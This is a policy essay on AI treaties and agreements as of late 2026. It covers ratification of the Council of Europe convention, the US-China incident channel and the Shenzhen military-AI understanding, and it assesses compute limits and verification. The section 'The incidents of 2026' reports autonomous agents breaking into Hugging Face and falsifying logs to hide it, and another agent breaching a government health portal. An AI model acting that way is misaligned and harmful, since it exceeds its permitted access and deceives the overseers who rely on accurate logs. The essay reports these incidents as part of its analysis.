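The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, and only the EU had ratified it by then.

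By the standards of other treaties, the AI convention isn't late yet. The median treaty in Mazzega's sample took 4.4 years from adoption to entry into force, and at that pace the convention would enter into force in October 2028. But those treaties often needed dozens of ratifications, and this one needs only five. The landmine ban received 40 ratifications within about a year of its adoption, while the AI convention had one after 29 months.

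Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, suggests two reasons for the delay. The convention has to go through the usual parliamentary votes and legal checks, and its entry into force would set up a conference of the parties to interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out. The article draws on Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mostly lets governments show that they support human rights in AI.

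This fits what Elsig and Milewicz found about signatures in general, and the convention's terms give it some support too. The EU, the only signatory that has ratified the convention, has declared that it will apply it to companies through its existing AI Act, so the convention may require little that EU law did not already require. Demanding terms can't be the main reason ratification has been slow, and governments probably see little to gain by hurrying.

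### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the background to the Manifold question, but agreed on no technical commitments. Talks continued on and off for two years. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of new channels for dialogue. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning talks on AI, according to Asia Times (2026).

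President Xi Jinping came to Washington in late September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel through which each government could contact the other about serious AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments had confirmed the channel, and judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

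The White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said that before the channel could work properly, each government would need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. On his view, the harder work was still to come after the September announcement, because a hotline is of little use to a government that doesn't hear about incidents at its own companies.

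Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The meeting, their third of the year, lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

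Even Bessent's account leaves the agreement's content uncertain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first speaks of "any military decisions" and later of launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is broader than Bessent's version because it isn't limited to the armed forces, but weaker because it describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement. Both accounts may well be accurate, but we should be cautious about treating Bessent's as a promise by China.

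Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Ng reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Bridgetown and Washington's view of global rules

On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

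At the end of the summit, Guterres called on governments to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted them to develop it within a year. The framework he had in mind included independent tests of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents.

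Even if governments meet that deadline, they will not have a treaty. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, described the framework as a structure to help countries build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

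Other governments have gone further in words. Thirty-two states and the European Commission have signed a call, started by Norway and Finland, for control of the most advanced AI models. On 12 November, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote was 405 to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is about AI in European institutions generally, and the parliament cannot open such negotiations itself.

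The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and Chinese experts were also expected. But Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that either government had committed to the call. It also cites Gill and Renata Dwan's article, which points out that neither country supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety.

American policy leaves little room for global rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 emphasised American dominance in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He also insisted that the understanding on military decisions was unrelated to that competition.

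Washington has thus been willing to make arrangements with Beijing, provided they leave both countries free to compete. This makes further bilateral statements fairly likely, but it is a poor sign for a treaty that controls AI development, because limits on development would affect that competition.

### Four clocks for four arrangements

The table applies the four periods used earlier for treaties. Only the convention has a ratification period, because the other arrangements need no ratification.

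| Arrangement | Negotiation | Ratification | Membership | Results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | about 5 years from 2019, or 2 from 2022 | unfinished after 29 months (October 2026) | not started | not started | binding once in force |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | about 2 months from July 2026, or 28 from May 2024 | none | both states from the start | no published rules for reporting incidents | announced by both governments |
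| Shenzhen understanding | unknown | none | both states, if Bessent is right | no published way to check | announced by Washington; Beijing's account differs |
| Bridgetown call | not started | none | open | not started | request to begin talks |

The incident channel looks very quick if we count from the Reuters report in July, but less so if we count from the first talks in Geneva. Whichever date we use, it is not a quick treaty, and neither were the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul.

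None of these arrangements would resolve either Metaculus question as "yes". China has not signed the Council of Europe convention, which might not qualify even if China had, because it leaves out most research and development. The dialogue and the hotline are not treaties. The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it, and the Bridgetown call is not binding.

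The Manifold question would not resolve "yes" either, since no joint statement has named a shared safety test. It also requires endorsement by a cabinet-level official or a direct deputy. Its American examples are the secretaries of state and commerce and the national security adviser, and do not include the Treasury secretary, who announced the Shenzhen understanding. This probably wouldn't matter in practice, but it shows how a real agreement could fail to count because of a detail that the question's author never expected to be important.

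Suppose a forecasting site had asked whether the United States and China would agree by the end of 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions. If a statement by one government were enough, Bessent's interview would probably settle the question as "yes". If both governments had to confirm the same commitment, the answer so far would be "no". Forecasters with the same beliefs about what would happen in Shenzhen could therefore have needed to give very different probabilities, depending on which rule applied.

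### Did anything arrive early?

No AI agreement has arrived earlier than a published probability implied. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1 per cent chance to an AI treaty by 2025, and the same chance to one if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale. There was no treaty in either case. Their unresolved forecasts have deadlines of 2030 or later.

The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to a surprise. Before the meeting, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she did not expect a major breakthrough. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country saw the risks. VOA also cited Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who said at a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

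If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump and Xi went a little beyond that. They agreed on a principle about a military subject, while the specialists had talked mainly about exchanging information and reporting incidents. But the principle has no published text or means of checking, so it is hardly the breakthrough that Sisson doubted would happen. None of the three gave a probability. I think the topic was mildly surprising, but how far the two governments were willing to bind themselves was less so.

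The September agreement was even less surprising. Anyone who had read the news in July knew that the two governments planned to talk about AI, and in April the rationale for the Manifold question had described a vague bilateral statement as fairly plausible. Someone who had last followed the subject in 2025, when the American plan stressed dominance, might have been more surprised. The Metaculus figures from October 2025 predate all three summits between Trump and Xi in 2026, so they can't show whether forecasters have since become more optimistic.

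### What two resolved forecasts can tell us

Only two of the forecasts above, the 1 per cent for 2025 and the 1 per cent that depended on TikTok, have both counted and resolved. In both cases there was no treaty. The forecasters have been right each time, but two questions are too few to prove them reliable.

If the forecasters were far too pessimistic and the true chance was 5 per cent each time, both questions would still have resolved "no" about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the forecasts were exactly right. That is a ratio of only about 1.09 to 1, so the results are almost no evidence that the forecasts were accurate rather than far too pessimistic.

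More questions of this kind would help little. If the true chance of a treaty were 5 per cent, we would need 59 independent questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But 59 questions would also produce at least one treaty about 45 per cent of the time if the true chance were 1 per cent, so a single treaty would not be good evidence that the forecasts were too pessimistic.

Short deadlines are a large part of the problem. The Metaculus question opened in March 2024, and its first part closed less than ten months later. The Paris Agreement took longer than that to go from adoption to entry into force. In 2024 nobody had drafted a treaty between the United States and China to control AI. Forecasters who thought such a treaty likely by 2035 would have given the same answer, about 1 per cent, as those who thought it impossible.

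The later deadlines will be more informative, but they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. If the two countries sign a treaty in 2029, that one event will resolve the signing forecasts for 2030, 2035 and 2040 as "yes". Before 2030, these questions can only resolve "yes", because a "no" has to wait for the deadline. The questions resolved by 2028 will therefore be the short-term ones, nearly all "no", and any long-term ones that came true early, which would not be a fair sample of forecasts about AI agreements.

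Even the outcome in 2030 will be modest evidence about whether the forecasters were too pessimistic. The October 2025 forecast gave a 26 per cent chance that both countries would sign, while a more hopeful view might give 50 per cent. A treaty by 2030 would favour the hopeful view by about 1.9 to 1, and no treaty would favour the forecasters by about 1.5 to 1. Someone who began with a firm opinion about the forecasters' pessimism could reasonably keep it in either case.

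## Does advanced AI meet the conditions that made other treaties fast?

Whether advanced AI meets the ten conditions for a fast treaty depends on the agreement. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents, which requires them to give up little. A treaty to limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) would require both to give up far more, and governments have not begun to negotiate one. The table rates the two agreements separately as of early December 2026, using the same tests as before. A question mark means the evidence is unclear, and a dash means there is no threshold to judge.

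| Condition | Incident notification | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or shock | yes | yes |
| Agreed science | ? | no |
| Cheap substitute | no | no |
| Few producers | yes | yes |
| Industry support | ? | ? |
| Leading state | yes | no |
| Deadline | no | no |
| No vetoes | no | no |
| Attainable threshold | yes | – |
| Payments | no | no |

Limits on AI development clearly meet only two conditions, as few as the failed biological weapons protocol met. But the earlier negotiations were coded after they had finished or stalled. Talks on AI limits haven't started, and governments could set a deadline, choose a forum and create a fund within months if they wanted to. The two conditions AI limits already meet don't predict speed well, because they were about as common in the slow negotiations as in the fast ones.

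### The incidents of 2026

During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The UN's scientific panel on AI said the Hugging Face breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, as quoted in The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

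These incidents drew enough attention to count as a shock, but they were harder to picture than the harm that preceded most of the earlier treaties. A break-in at a software company offers no image comparable to a photograph of a child who has lost a leg to a mine. The cause of a computer failure can also be hard to establish. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that people feared AI-powered cyberattacks when air traffic control, banking and other networks failed later in the year, but networks also fail for ordinary reasons.

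American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in 2024, so the July breach didn't start the talks, but it may explain why the two governments chose incident notification. Days before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held about eight hours of talks in New York, which included discussion of a notification mechanism.

The breach did much less to advance limits on development. Before the summit, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and, according to The Tribune, he has kept calling the wider alarm a "hoax".

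Even the atomic bomb, a far greater shock, didn't produce quick limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when governments seriously considered radical proposals. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN, would have given an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The plan failed, and the nuclear powers accepted no limit on testing until 1963.

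### Scientists agree on the danger more than on what to limit

Many scientists have publicly agreed that advanced AI is dangerous. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including leading figures from the United States and China, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thirty-three countries contributed to an international report on AI safety in January 2025.

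They agree much less about how likely disaster is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best remedies would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

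The ozone negotiators also lacked agreed science in 1987, but kilograms of CFCs were an obvious quantity to limit. Most AI proposals use training compute, the number of calculations needed to create a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that proposed treaties would start to regulate models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues, who want a strict limit, admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

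Regulators could limit what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it, but tests of dangerous abilities are still immature. Britain's AI Security Institute says such tests cannot certify a system as safe. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A treaty is still possible, but this kind of disagreement gives any government that wants a weak limit a credible argument for one.

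### What a state would give up

People could keep using existing AI models during a pause in development. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years, which governments would enforce through chip design. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of little practical use for training. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that these chips run existing models very efficiently. They could be a cheap substitute for training-capable chips at a company that uses AI to answer customers' questions.

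A pause in AI development would offer no substitute for the medical advances that AI developers promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has a reason to be optimistic. But a government that believed him would expect a ten-year pause to do great harm by delaying those cures.

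Governments also want to stay ahead of their rivals, and existing models won't keep them ahead. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government in this position can slow down safely only if its rival does too. This makes frontier AI more like chemical weapons than like CFCs, which users could replace regardless of what others did.

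Either country could also see a limit as unfair. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead. But China might object that stopping now would make that lead permanent. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to secure American dominance, and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

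### Few producers, for now

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so AI easily meets the condition of five or fewer parties. Several stages of advanced chip production are also near-monopolies. Two governments could therefore restrain most frontier development, as three governments did with nuclear testing when they banned tests in the atmosphere.

But the number of producers could grow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) already refers to "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, so in a few years many others may be able to train a model that only a few companies can train today. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, including China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to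 train. A treaty could stop developers from training more models like these, but it couldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Advanced AI becomes cheaper to copy over time, whereas a CFC plant was no cheaper to copy in 1990 than in 1987. If governments wait for clearer evidence about AI, more countries may be able to build it, and an agreement may then need many more signatures.

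### Companies want rules, but not necessarily a treaty

Like the American CFC producers who accepted international controls in 1986, OpenAI has a competitive reason to want common rules. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

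In September, Amodei had called for slower progress. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he outlined a law that would let governments block models they judged unsafe. It might also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He said Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

These proposals are for national laws and industry standards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should keep their advantage in computing power over China. The Decoder read an earlier Amodei essay as a plan for cooperation mainly among democracies, with export controls against autocracies.

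The CFC producers wanted common limits, but Anthropic wants to slow its Chinese competitors by keeping chips from them. That would be hard to combine with a treaty that treats the US and China alike. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects instead that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

Chip makers have less reason to support limits. Nvidia makes chips that companies use to train frontier models, and the ten-year pause would end production of such chips. Nvidia could perhaps sell inference-only chips instead, as DuPont sold substitutes for CFCs, but it would risk losing a very strong market position.

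The companies' statements are therefore good evidence that they would accept some regulation, and weak evidence that they would back an international limit.

### Leaders, forums and the remaining conditions

In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched a call for control of frontier AI, initiated by Norway and Finland. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They want mandatory testing with outside review, and they want the UN to consider a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency that could set standards and verify compliance. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. He welcomed the calls in the leaders' UN speeches but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

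The table has a "no" for a leading state because the leaders behind the AI call have not proposed a specific treaty with a signing date, as Axworthy did for landmines. Support in Washington comes mostly from people without the power to negotiate a treaty. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, but the president decides which treaties to pursue.

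Incident notification has a leader in Bessent, who promoted it in a speech on 10 November, and it had a suitable forum. Either government could veto the September agreement, but this hardly matters when only two states are negotiating and both want the result. Supporters of limits on development could get a text adopted by vote in the UN General Assembly, but they couldn't make the United States or China ratify it.

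Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions where that fails. The ozone treaty used a similar mix of money and trade restrictions. No government has offered to fund the proposal.

### A ban without the United States and China

If the governments behind the call copied the Ottawa method and agreed among themselves not to train more powerful models, the delay would depend mainly on whether the United States and China joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused and no one else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A pause by every country except these two would gain almost no time, because the leading developers would carry on.

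Countries that stay out of a treaty are a bigger problem for AI than they were for landmines. A country that cleared its mines made its own fields safer whatever the United States did, but a ban on training AI models in Norway would not protect Norwegians from a model trained in Texas.

The landmine ban seems to have influenced some governments it didn't bind, as supporters can point out. But armies were already losing interest in mines, whereas governments and companies are investing more in AI.

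Market rules are a more promising version of this reply. The EU's AI Act already treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk. A larger group of countries could require outside testing of any model sold in their markets, and developers would be reluctant to lose so many customers. Some important suppliers are also outside the two leading countries, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing advanced chips.

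But companies can comply with such rules where they apply and ignore them elsewhere, as European aerosol makers did with the American CFC ban. An AI developer could submit one model for testing in Europe while it trained a more dangerous one elsewhere. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so rules for products on sale might not have covered them.

### How inspectors could check compute

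Governments count CFCs by weight, and scientists can check the reported totals by measuring CFC levels in the air. Chemical weapons inspectors visit plants and storage sites to look for known poisons and their ingredients.

Training a model leaves no airborne trace. An inspector can count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use, but must then find out what the chips have been used for, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one.

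Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would find existing chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have constant physical access to these facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.

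Inspectors would have to find clusters that a medium-sized company could afford. Sixteen chips, the limit, cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10²² operations in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A cluster of 1,600 would reach 10²⁴ in 18 days and cost about $50 million at the same price.

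The concentrated supply of chips makes limiting compute easier than it sounds. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which is also true of CFCs but not of most things that matter in AI. The harder problem is that a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous models, because the same amount of compute trains a better model every year. A kilogram of CFC-11, by contrast, does about the same damage whenever someone releases it.

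For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods. Inspectors would check this mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, because people can develop algorithms without a factory. This part of the agreement is more like the biological weapons protocol, under which inspectors would have faced small programmes and ordinary-looking equipment.

Inspections could also reveal secrets. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing more complex technology required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Chemical weapons negotiators reduced a similar problem by letting states cover sensitive equipment, but it is harder to cover part of a chip and still learn what it has computed.

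### What the proposals would require

The table compares the incident channel with four proposed limits. The precedents are rough matches, and I chose all of them except START, the American-Soviet nuclear arms treaty of 1991.

| Agreement | Main terms | Who must take part | How it could end | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | governments alert each other to serious incidents | United States and China | either stops using it | nuclear accident convention |
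| Scher and colleagues | no training above 10²⁴ operations; limits on research | United States and China first, then nearly all states | when superintelligence can be built safely | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Finke | a cap on training compute | NATO members and China | after five years, or seven if extended; four months' notice to leave | START |
| Scholefield and colleagues | audits above a compute threshold; safety institutes can order a pause | states with frontier developers | a pause depends on the audits | biological weapons protocol |
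| Inference-only chips | no new chips that can train frontier models | states with the main chip makers | after about ten years | Montreal Protocol |

Like the 1986 nuclear accident convention, the incident channel leaves both countries free to continue the dangerous activity. But an AI incident can be easier to hide than fallout. Although the victims of a break-in may notice it, people outside a company may never learn that a model escaped its controls during research. Governments will be more tempted to keep such incidents quiet.

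The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and points out that both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The governments that the channel connects have no shared definition of an AI incident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and a government might well want to report the accidents but not the attacks.

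Bessent also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This resembles the sharing of ozone research under the Vienna Convention. Limits on CFCs followed within two and a half years. The governments in Vienna had set a target date for those limits, but the United States and China have not set one for limits on AI.

A cap on compute alone would most resemble the Partial Test Ban. The superpowers kept developing nuclear weapons by testing underground, and AI developers could keep improving their models through better data and algorithms. Finke accepts this and describes his cap as a way to limit development, not pause it. Governments would probably agree to it more readily than to the research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft, but it would do less to limit AI development.

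The right to leave involves a similar compromise. The START treaty ran for 15 years and let either country withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a clause with the same wording to leave a missile defence treaty in 2002. If a treaty has no exit clause, international law normally allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or all parties consent. A government unsure how AI will develop would hesitate to sign a treaty without an exit clause.

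Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. But the same clause would let a member prepare in secret, give notice and start training soon afterwards. He says he would not recommend the clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

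He also reverses the order governments followed on ozone. He would impose the limits at once and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This would save time at the start, but governments would have to accept the limits before knowing what would lift them.

### Is AI moving too fast for a treaty?

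In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI. In four years, he writes, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Finke contrasts AI's pace with that of ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear. If they are right, governments can't spend twelve years negotiating an AI treaty, as they did with the one on chemical weapons.

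Delay can make a fixed compute limit much less strict. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, and negotiators choose a limit of 10²⁴ operations on the first day of talks. If the treaty takes 2.1 years from formal talks to entry into force, as the Montreal Protocol did, the limit will by then allow models that would have needed about 10²⁵ operations at the start. If it takes 4.9 years, as the Paris Agreement did, the limit will allow models that would have needed more than 2 × 10²⁶.

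The harm from delay is also harder to undo with AI than it was with ozone. Chlorine in the atmosphere declines once countries stop adding to it, so even a late treaty helps. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, a limit on training new models won't remove it. Scher and colleagues say that verification may also become harder as chips spread.

Companies' self-imposed delays won't make up the difference. Anthropic's six-week delay was about a twentieth of the time the Montreal Protocol took.

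But governments can negotiate faster than usual. Austria circulated a draft landmine treaty within weeks of Axworthy's invitation, and the nuclear accident convention was ready five months after Chernobyl. Scher and colleagues have already published a complete draft agreement on AI, partly to give leaders a starting point for negotiations if they suddenly want one. But a draft can't create the political will for an agreement, which Scher and colleagues concede does not yet exist.

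Negotiators can also leave the compute limit until last, or make it as easy to adjust as the limits in the Montreal Protocol. Such an adjustment would take six months to become binding. In that time, at the hypothetical rate, the limit would become too loose by a factor of about 1.7, but regulators could allow for this by setting it lower to begin with. Some researchers want revisions every couple of months, which would require a faster procedure. Even that may be too slow if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, as Amodei fears. At anything like the current pace, however, members could probably adjust a treaty quickly enough once it was in force, and most of the danger lies in the years before the United States and China agree to one.
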